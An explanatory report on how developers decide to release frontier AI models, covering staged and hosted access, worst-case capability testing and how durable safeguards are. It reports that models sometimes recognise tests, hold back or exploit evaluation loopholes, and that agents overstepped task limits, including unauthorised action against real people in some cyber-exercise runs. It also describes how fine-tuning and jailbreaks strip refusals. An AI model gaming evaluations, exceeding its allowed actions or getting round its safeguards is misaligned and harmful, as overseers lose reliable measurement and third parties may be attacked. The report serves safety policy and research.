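# How developers decide whether and how to release a frontier AI model

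## What a release decision is, and the control each kind of release leaves

A release decision is a developer's choice about who may use a new AI model, in what form and on what terms. It matters most for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability at the time, because skills that help a programmer or a biologist can also help an attacker. People once discussed the decision as a choice between publishing the model and withholding it, but developers now have a range of options, which differ mainly in how much control the developer keeps once other people are using the model.

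### Weights, fine-tuning and hosting

A trained language model is a large file of numbers called weights, which training adjusts gradually until the model produces useful output. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Running the trained model costs far less, so anyone with a copy of the file gets most of the value of that training without paying for it.

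Anyone with a copy of the model's weights can also change them. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, which adjusts the weights to suit a particular job such as legal drafting. Developers also use it for refusal training, in which they show the model harmful requests paired with refusals until it usually declines such requests. Because refusal training works by changing the weights, more fine-tuning can undo it. Other safeguards run outside the model, such as a misuse classifier, a separate program that screens requests and answers and blocks or flags the harmful ones.

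A hosted model stays on servers that the developer controls, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface (API) without getting a copy of its weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Many people call such models "open source", but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that open source traditionally means public code and data too, and that many "open" AI releases leave those out.

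### GPT-2 and the first staged release

The practice of releasing a model in steps goes back to GPT-2, which OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters (individual weights) and could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the full model because people might use it to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. It published a much smaller version instead, but said it was not sure this was the right decision. Some researchers firmly disagreed with the decision, and an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), called on the company to release the model.

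OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps over nine months, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). The version with 124 million parameters came out in February, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Between steps, OpenAI watched public forums for signs of misuse and gave four research partners early access to the larger versions, under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. Partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text. Text from the three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, and OpenAI took the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model. Partners at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong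 evidence of misuse.

That last finding carries limited weight because the monitoring covered public discussion, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that state-backed groups are hard to observe. Withholding the model was also becoming less effective, since students at Brown University had already published a similar one, partly to show that they could. OpenAI released every stage of GPT-2 as a download, so it could stop before the next stage but could not withdraw a model it had already released.

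### From a yes-or-no choice to a range

Shevlane (2022) argued in *Structured Access* that developers had focused too narrowly on which information to publish and which to conceal. A model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use, so a developer can let people use it without giving them a copy. Concealing only some of the information works badly because no level of disclosure limits users to beneficial uses. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft researchers that sometimes produced offensive text. The researchers published the model but left out the final piece of code for generating replies. Users who found substitute code online could use the model fully, while the rest could not use it at all.

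Shevlane's alternative, structured access, lets people interact with a model at arm's length and needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop people from altering or rebuilding the model to escape the use controls. Hosting the model suits both kinds, since the user has no file to alter. When OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API, it permitted some uses outright, such as extracting keywords, banned others, such as spam, and judged sensitive ones individually. It could also watch for violations, block offenders and change the rules later. Shevlane classed the release of GPT-2 as selective disclosure rather than structured access.

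One criticism of structured access is that it centralises power with the developer. Shevlane replied that a download lets each user do as they like with the model, but gives them no say over how anyone else uses it. People gain that say only if governments or independent bodies set the rules of access. He is right about what a download gives users, but the criticism still holds wherever those outside rules do not yet exist, because the developer decides alone.

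Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, placed release options on a scale with six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. More open releases make outside audits and research easier but make risks harder to control. Staged release fits the scale awkwardly because it describes a path over time that could end at any of the other levels. A developer can also release one model at several levels at once. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, imagine a company that gives the weights to a government safety institute, fine-tuning to trusted researchers and a chat window to the public. They call this arrangement an access regime.

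### The routes, and what the developer can still do

The most closed option is to keep the model for internal use, as Google at first did with its image generator Imagen. A developer can also give access to selected partners. Business Today (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model to a chosen group under Project Glasswing. Or the developer can host the model for vetted applicants, or for everyone who signs up.

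Companies often combine these routes. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers and API developers to follow within days (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). OpenAI reserved the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers. Since 2019, the meaning of "staged release" has shifted from releasing progressively larger models to gradually widening access to a single model.

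With hosted fine-tuning, customers send training examples, and the developer produces a customised version of the model that stays on the developer's servers. In a gated download, approved recipients get the model file, usually after accepting terms. With an open-weights release, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, anyone can download the file.

The table applies Shevlane's account of a host's powers and Solaiman's account of downloads to each release route. Monitoring means seeing what people do with the model, limiting means restricting what they can do or how much, and patching means correcting the model or its filters. Banning cuts off one user, while withdrawing ends everyone's access to the model or a version of it.

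| Route | Monitor | Limit | Patch | Ban | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Selected partners, hosted | Yes | Yes, by contract and filter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hosted, with vetting | Yes, by known user | Yes, by user and purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hosted for all | Yes, at much larger volume | Yes, by filter and rate limit | Yes | Yes, by account | Yes |
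| Hosted fine-tuning | Yes, including the training examples | Partly: customers' training can weaken refusals | Yes, though custom versions may need retraining | Yes | Yes |
| Gated download | No | By choice of recipient and by contract | Only where recipients install the update | Only from later downloads | Only the official copy |
| Open weights | No | By licence terms alone | Only where users install the update | No | Only the official copy |

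A "yes" means only that the developer has the power, which it may not use well. For example, a company can read its logs and still miss an attack.

A developer's control drops sharply between hosted fine-tuning and gated downloads. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes that fine-tuning can override a hosted model's guardrails even when the customer means no harm, but the host can still stop serving the result. Once the weights have been downloaded, the developer depends on every recipient to keep them private. Solaiman considered gating an unreliable mechanism for downloads, though still a barrier worth having. Her example of a leak is Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator. The company planned to start with hosted access and publish the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

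### The one-way property

A developer can release a hosted model's weights at any time, but nobody can make the model closed again afterwards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call open-weight releases "one-directional" and treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of the subject in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai.

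*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025 that show the difference. In April the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which was eventually downloaded more than three million times a month from the sharing platform Hugging Face. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch. A platform can delist a model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates as a significant barrier for casual malicious users, but a determined one can find a copy that somebody else has kept.

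Hosting is not fully reversible either. The developer cannot take back answers that the model has already given, and a rival may have trained an imitation on them. Someone could also steal the weights, although there was no confirmed public case of this as of December 2025.

An unsure developer has a reason to host the model first, because it can learn from real use and open the weights later, but it cannot take back weights it has already released. Casper and colleagues include this kind of staged deployment among their technical priorities, and Kembery and Reed urge particular caution over any form of access that a company cannot retract. However, while hosting a model, a developer sees what people do with the safeguards in place and learns much less about what someone who plans to remove them would do.

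### Availability is not access

Solaiman and colleagues argue that the debate about release focuses on the wrong thing, because a developer can make a model available to everyone while few people can use it. They distinguish three conditions: resourcing (whether a person can afford the hardware), technical usability (whether they have the skill to use the model, or an interface that doesn't require it) and utility (whether the model is useful to them, for example in their own language).

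By their estimates, running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on one's own machines took at least eight high-end Nvidia processors at about $25,000 each, or $200,000, even at reduced numerical precision. DeepSeek v3 needed about $256,000 worth of processors. Servers cost extra in both cases. DeepSeek's own API charged $1.10 for a million tokens (word fragments) of output. A closed model with a good chat window may therefore reach far more people, including malicious people with no technical skill, than an open model that needs such expensive hardware.

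The objection is right that "open" doesn't mean everyone has the model, but it is less reassuring about misuse. Hobbyists can't afford the hardware, but a state or a large criminal group can, so Tse and colleagues expect the misuse risk of the largest open-weight models to concentrate among well-resourced actors. People can also rent processors by the hour, or use a smaller model trained to imitate the large one; some versions of DeepSeek's R1 run on a personal computer. Costs can also fall after release, when the developer can no longer withdraw the weights.

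### What open weights offer

The case for open weights rests on things that hosting supplies poorly or not at all.

Many advocates of releasing weights give research as their main reason. Some work on how models function internally requires the weights, and outsiders who have them can check a developer's claims without asking permission. DeepSeek's R1 gave independent safety researchers a near-frontier model to study. Shevlane suggested that hosts could provide some of these research benefits without releasing the weights by running researchers' tools for them, but the host would then decide which researchers and tools to allow. The weights alone are not enough to reproduce the training, which would also require the data and code.

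A hospital or a ministry can keep its records private by running an open-weight model on its own premises, without an internet connection if necessary. Local control also lets it adapt the model to a minority language or a specialised task that the original developer would not support, and the version it relies on will not change unexpectedly. Security teams can also run open-weight models on their own premises to look for flaws in their systems.

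Another benefit is more competition. Firms and countries that could never pay for frontier training can build on someone else's model, which makes a few rich companies less dominant. Few studies measure the economic gain directly, so Özcan and colleagues had to infer it from studies of open-source software and open science. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that these benefits may outweigh the added risk for models not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk the decision-maker will tolerate. For models that might be dangerous, the general benefits are not enough to decide on, and the developer has to examine the particular model.

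That means answering seven questions before choosing a route:

1. What could a skilled and well-funded actor get the model to do, with its safeguards removed and further training added?
2. Will the safeguards built into the weights survive once other people hold them?
3. Can the developer see misuse when it happens, and cut off the people responsible?
4. How much would the release add to what people can already do with other models and tools (its marginal risk), and whom would a delay hold back?
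5. What would releasing, delaying or withholding the model do to the developer's business and to its rivals?
6. What may the developer permit in a licence, and what do export controls allow?
7. If a danger appears after release, what can anyone still undo?

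## Dangerous capability: what the model could do in the worst case

Worst-case capability is what a skilled and well-funded actor could get a model to do after removing its safeguards and training it further. It can be very different from what the model does for ordinary users at release. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) measured both for gpt-oss-120b in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The released model scored zero on a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. The team also trained a private copy that no longer refused, and it scored higher than their estimate for human experts, which was about 20%. The released model's score showed that its refusal training worked, but not how capable the model would be without it.

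What attackers have done with AI models so far can lag behind what the models can do, so a record of little misuse is weak evidence that a new model is safe to release. Early in November 2026, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents. AI was already uncovering software flaws in very large numbers, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, though the attackers exploited no new weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

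### Why the release route changes what to measure

Tse and colleagues argue that a developer can judge a hosted model as deployed, with its instructions, refusal training and monitoring in place, because that is the system customers will use. For an open-weight model, the developer has to assess what a well-resourced actor could make the model do by fine-tuning it, since that actor doesn't have to keep the refusals or run the filters.

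Testing a model "as deployed" still has to account for people who try to get around its safeguards. They may use a jailbreak, which is a prompt that tricks a model into answering a request it would normally refuse, or split a harmful task into steps that look harmless. When Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o3, a hosted OpenAI model, they ran the biology tests on a version of o3 without refusals, as an upper estimate of what an attacker might get from the public version. A careful developer therefore tests even a hosted model without safeguards, then separately assesses how much of that ability the safeguards block. With open weights, the second step is mostly unnecessary unless the safeguards built into the weights can survive tampering.

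### From a threat scenario to a decision

An assessment starts with a threat scenario, which sets out who would cause what harm and how the model would help. For biology, OpenAI worried most about novices who might create a known threat with the model's help. For cybersecurity, it expected most catastrophic harm to come from advanced attackers using AI to do more of what they already do. The scenario also shows which abilities to test. Tse and colleagues single out bottleneck capabilities, the ones that most directly determine whether someone can carry out the harm. Troubleshooting is one example, because a person who cannot work out why a laboratory procedure failed may get no further, however much they have read. In several biology tests, models therefore have to find the mistake in a protocol.

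Next, the developer chooses the actor. The table lists the four tiers of actor that Tse and colleagues describe, with a matching kind of test for each.

| Actor | What they can do | A matching test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Runs the model with standard software, copies published jailbreaks and other ready-made bypass tools | The released model, under known jailbreaks |
| Skilled developer | Fine-tunes or edits the model on a single machine with public tools | The model after light modification |
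| Professional team | Fine-tunes the whole model and builds agent software around it | The model after heavier training, with good tools |
| Well-resourced actor | Has expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to a developer's | The model after the best training the developer itself can manage |

The tiers affect one another. A professional team can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and publish the result, which an ordinary user can then download with no skill. A developer therefore can't dismiss a dangerous modification just because few people could make it, since one of them may share it.

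An actor who could train an equally good model from scratch gains little from somebody else's release. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker just below that level, with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and perhaps several million dollars to spend on computing time, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss. That seems the right attacker to worry about, since a release makes the largest difference to someone who can modify a frontier model but cannot build one.

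Many developers are much vaguer about who might misuse a model. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) compared the safety policies that twelve developers had published by April 2026. Magic, an AI coding company, described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. But Microsoft wrote of "low-skilled" actors in its cybersecurity section, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no actor at all for either cyber or mass-casualty weapons. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had largely published no such policies, although they have the least control over their models after release. Zhang proposes that developers specify six attributes of the attacker before testing: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

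The number of attempts a test allows can change its result. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts will probably fail a test that allows five tries and pass one that allows several hundred. The right limit depends on whether the imagined attacker has the time and money to keep trying, and on whether anyone would notice.

Developers test the model mainly in three ways. Automated tests give it questions or practical tasks. They are cheap to repeat but poor at imitating a person who works with a model over weeks. In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers. An uplift trial gives one group of people the model and another group ordinary resources, then compares their work. Zhang cites a March 2026 trial by Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley, in which novices with several leading models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with only internet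 search. An uplift trial comes closest to the harm in the scenario, though answering questions correctly still falls far short of building a working weapon.

The developer then compares the result with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it has promised in advance to strengthen safeguards or withhold the model. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a "High" threshold and a more serious "Critical" one. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The thresholds are defined in words, not test scores, so a committee has to decide whether a model's scores amount to "meaningful" help.

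The last step is to set a safety margin. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers treat an open-weight model as having crossed a threshold at a lower level of measured capability than a hosted one, because more people can modify it and no one can monitor them. For example, a developer might halt a hosted release if the model completed a simulated attack in half its attempts, but halt an open-weight release at one in five. These numbers are only illustrative, since Tse and colleagues leave the size of the margin to judgement. They would also vary it with how well society could cope, because the same model is more dangerous where hospitals run unpatched software. In their scheme, developers release a model as open weights if its risk is broadly acceptable and stage or restrict the release if the risk is tolerable. If the model crosses a red line, they withhold it until they have evaluated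 it again.

### Why a test score is a lower bound

Developers need a margin partly because a test establishes only the minimum a model can do. If the model fails to complete an attack, somebody with better tools, more examples or more patience may still get it to succeed. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". The same month, Anthropic wrote that it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. The company expected that ruling out its next threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible".

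Testing a deliberately modified model gives much better evidence of what an attacker could extract than testing the released version, but the true ceiling may still be higher. If a team tries to make a model dangerous and fails, it has shown only that it failed with the data and budget it had. Tse and colleagues say that such tests give a tighter upper bound, which seems too generous for this reason.

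Tse and colleagues report, from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model that recognises a test might hold back, in which case its score understates what it can do. Exploiting a loophole inflates the score, so it can't be treated even as a lower bound on the model's capability. OpenAI has taken precautions against loopholes, though these don't reveal whether a model is holding back. For gpt-oss, it blocked websites that contained solutions to the test challenges. For a later model, it built new tasks from recently disclosed flaws in case the model had seen the older tasks in training.

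### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

The gpt-oss study is a rare public example of a developer assessing the worst case before releasing a model's weights. OpenAI used its best training methods to see how dangerous it could make gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two models it planned to publish. It never released the modified versions. Wallace and colleagues point out that developers of open-weight models had previously reported mainly how often the released version refused harmful requests.

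OpenAI trained the model further to remove its refusals, after which the model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general ability. OpenAI also tried to raise the model's skill in biology and cybersecurity as far as possible, using specialist material and, for biology, practice in searching the web. It left out AI that improves itself, the third danger its policy tracks, because it judged the model to be far below the threshold for it.

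The training improved the model's performance in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. It did well on written questions but stayed below the expert level at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though OpenAI had prepared extra training material for that weakness. The modified model scored one point higher than o3, which OpenAI had placed below High, on a test of tacit knowledge (practical know-how that textbooks leave out), but it scored lower than o3 on the company's other biology tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests, and the modified model performed about as well as o3 on average across them. It also scored roughly three to five points above the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

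The cybersecurity training achieved very little. OpenAI used capture-the-flag challenges (puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program to find hidden text) and cyber ranges (simulated networks). On professional-level puzzles, the modified model improved slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3. On the five cyber ranges, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures were general, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. A patient attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but doing so on a live network would probably attract attention.

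OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the modified model did not reach High in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI also found that on most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Both findings contributed to its decision to publish the weights in August 2025.

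One reason for caution about the result is that the company that wanted to release the model also designed the test and judged the outcome, although SecureBio's involvement helps. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they may have underestimated the model's maximum capability. Their training sets were small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws, and their agent tools were basic. They also did not try restoring the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Some scores were uncertain by several percentage points, which matters when the gap to a comparison model is about the same size.

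OpenAI did not give the rival open-weight models the same malicious training, so its comparisons underestimated what those models could do in the worst case and, if anything, made gpt-oss look more dangerous beside them. On balance, the study supports the narrow conclusion that a capable team with a large budget could not push gpt-oss to High in 2025. That conclusion does not extend to later models, and Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued.

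### Kimi K3, four days before its weights were due

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a hosted model and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

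One test, a cyber range called The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models and 11 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model at such tasks in June. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while two of the best hosted models completed it in six and seven out of ten.

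The other test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 tasks, while the leading models averaged 20.

The testers found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was well behind the frontier in attack skills but ahead of the other open-weight models. It could sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network by itself if someone gave it a way in and told it to attack. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of task, so an attacker would not have to remove its refusals before using it for them.

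The single complete attack deserves more weight than the average. If the true success rate is one in ten and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Success would be harder in practice, because the simulation has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route that its designers planted. The zero on ExploitBench does not rule out some ability, since a model that could write a working attack for 7% of such flaws would still score 0 out of 41 about one time in twenty.

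The assessment could not show Moonshot what Kimi K3 could do in the worst case. UK AISI and CAISI called it preliminary, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a selection of tests. They based their overall estimate of its cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. They reported no attempt to train the model further, which OpenAI had done with gpt-oss, and they did not assess its biological capabilities. The assessment was also published only four days before the planned release of the weights, which left little time to act on any concerning results. The results were a sound comparison of the unmodified Kimi K3 with other unmodified models, which is the starting point for assessing an open-weight release.

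### A "Critical" model as a hosted product

OpenAI faced the same kind of evidence about a far more capable model and released it anyway, on its own servers. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached this threshold. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach it.

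Tests gave strong evidence that GPT-6 Astra could find and exploit software flaws. It scored 100% on ExploitBench. On OpenAI's new set of 20 recent V8 flaws, it found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In tests with human experts, it built a complete attack on a hardened browser. The attack ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

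In December the UK institute added a test on its hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, a network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke through in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A setup error gave it a head start, and no security team was watching the network. The institute had also switched off the cyber safeguards that OpenAI uses to try to keep this ability from the public.

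The case for hosting such a model rests mainly on that last condition. OpenAI's policy allows the release of a Critical model if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI concluded that Astra's did. The company delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen them. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses classifiers, monitors accounts, restricted the first release, and applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers risky. Astra's cyber skills help defenders as well. For example, OpenAI is reporting the two new V8 flaws to the software's maintainers. If the safeguards turn out to be weaker than OpenAI thought, it can tighten them or switch the model off.

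The case against release starts with the same 91.5% refusal rate. The model did not refuse the other 8.5% of jailbreak requests, and an attacker can keep rewording. With ten independent tries at that rate, the chance of at least one getting past the refusals would be almost 60%. This figure is not the risk to the public, because real attempts are not independent and the other layers may catch what the model lets through. But it means the argument for release depends heavily on those layers, which OpenAI assessed itself and the UK results did not measure. Thesis9 is right that the December test does not show that someone using the public version could break into a real company, but the test does not rule that out either.

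A second objection is that the model might cause harm without any malicious user. OpenAI treats this as a separate danger and reports progress on it. In a test designed to tempt models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their task, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of cases and Astra in none. But Gooding, writing for the security company Socket in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, pointed to independent tests that found the model overstepping the limits of its tasks, along with gaps in monitoring. The UK institute's *Incident Report* of August 2026 describes a cyber exercise run 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations outside the test.

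Access has also widened quickly. *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had rated a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Terra, as Critical and released it to all its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users. More users mean more attempts to bypass the safeguards. OpenAI launched Terra as an ordinary product, although a Critical rating had previously led to a delay.

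Hosting a Critical model is defensible if the safeguards hold, which outsiders could check by repeating the Zero Energy test with the safeguards on and a determined attacker trying to defeat them. Publishing the weights of an equally capable model would be much harder to defend, because the developer's classifiers, account checks and ability to switch the model off would not apply to copies run elsewhere. The December results would then describe what anyone with the hardware could do after removing the refusals.

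## Safeguard durability: whether protections survive once others hold the weights

To test the worst case for gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues removed the model's refusals because they expected an attacker to do the same. Whether that assumption is fair depends on safeguard durability, which is how well a protection built into the weights survives when somebody modifies the model, on purpose or by accident. A durable safeguard could let a developer publish the weights of a model that it would otherwise have to keep on its own servers. So far nobody has shown a safeguard that withstands a determined attacker, though some are much harder to undo than others.

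### What comes with the download

A developer can protect a model by leaving hazardous material out of its training, by training it to behave safely, or by running controls around it, such as misuse classifiers and account checks. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues point out in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) that these external controls cannot constrain someone who downloads the weights and runs the model directly.

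Protections built into the weights are downloaded with the model, but some are harder to undo than others. An attacker has to teach a model a subject it never learned, but if the model learned the subject and was then trained to refuse questions about it, the attacker only has to change that behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes safety fine-tuning as often a "wrapper" around abilities that remain. The difference between missing knowledge and trained refusal explains most of what experimenters have found since.

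People also weaken safeguards without meaning to. A company might fine-tune a model on its own documents and not notice for months, if ever, that the model now answers requests it used to refuse. Tse and colleagues note that common, harmless datasets can have this effect, and Özcan and colleagues add that standard evaluations often miss it. If the company then publishes its version or offers it through an API, malicious users can get a model with weakened safeguards without doing any fine-tuning.

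*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats accidental removal of a safeguard as an average-case problem and deliberate removal as a worst-case one. A safeguard that survives most ordinary fine-tuning solves much of the accidental problem. It does little against deliberate removal if even one practical attack works, since the attacker will use that one.

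### Refusal training

Developers of open-weight models rely mainly on refusal training, which works reasonably well on ordinary users but is easy to undo. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that it breaks down after a handful of fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment to the weights based on a batch of examples.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. It scored each model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general-knowledge test, because a badly damaged model is of little use to a criminal. Without that condition, one model scored as very harmful even though its general-knowledge score had fallen from 59% to 18%.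 With it, every model scored above 0.74 after at least one attack, including five with extra defences.

Larger models were no more resistant in preliminary tests, where fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score to 0.86 and a 70-billion-parameter model's to 0.93. Harmless fine-tuning also weakened refusals, but by much less. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a popular model, averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning.

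### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Unlearning is meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. The developer trains the finished model further so that it does badly on a hazardous subject but keeps its other abilities. Researchers usually check the result with WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge that is close to weapons work but harmless in itself. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing about the subject scores about 25% by guessing.

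Tamper-resistant training goes a step further by rehearsing the attack. In the method that Tamirisa and colleagues called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), the developer first unlearns the subject. It then simulates an attacker's fine-tuning, looks at what the attacked model can do, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would have achieved less. After several hundred rounds, the weights should sit somewhere from which it is hard to relearn the subject. In symbols, TAR searches for weights θ that minimise

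a · E[S(attack(θ))] + b · G(θ)

Here S is a penalty that grows as the attacked model regains hazardous knowledge, E averages S over the simulated attacks, and G is a penalty for losing general ability. The numbers a and b weight the two penalties. For biosecurity, Tamirisa and colleagues set a to 4 and b to 1, giving resistance to attacks four times the weight of preserving general ability.

They tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct against 26 fine-tuning attacks. Most of these ran for 500 steps, although the simulated attacks used in training ran for only 64. The table compares TAR's biosecurity results with those of two ordinary unlearning methods, LLMU and RMU.

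| Version of the model | Other subjects, at release | Biosecurity, at release | Biosecurity, after the attacks (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Unlearning (LLMU) | 65.5% | 29.9% | 61.3% |
| Unlearning (RMU) | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

Ordinary unlearning barely reduced the model's general knowledge, but attacks recovered most of the hazardous knowledge. TAR kept the hazardous-knowledge score fairly close to random guessing under attack, but accuracy on other subjects fell by 10.6 percentage points, averaged across its use in biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity. When Tamirisa and colleagues used TAR to protect refusals, the gain was much smaller.

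A slightly earlier method had seemed even stronger. *Representation Noising* (2024) describes training that pushes a model's internal response to harmful text towards random noise. In tests on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model, resistance was complete in some settings, and the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

### Why the durability claims failed

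Qi and colleagues reran the tests for both methods on the published models, mostly using attacks each method was supposed to withstand. For Representation Noising, they changed only the order of the training examples, which the original test had kept fixed, and ran each attack five times. At two of the three training speeds they tried, the worst of the five runs left the defended model about as harmful as the undefended one.

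TAR did no better when retested. Qi and colleagues repeated three of the attacks that Tamirisa and colleagues had tested, running each five times. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these failed completely and the third recovered only part of the hazardous knowledge. In the repeats, the best run of each attack scored above 60% on the biosecurity questions, so an attacker could have got past the defence by trying again.

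An early version of TAR scored no better than guessing in the standard format, but above 45% when the researchers asked the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. A later version no longer had this weakness, but it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

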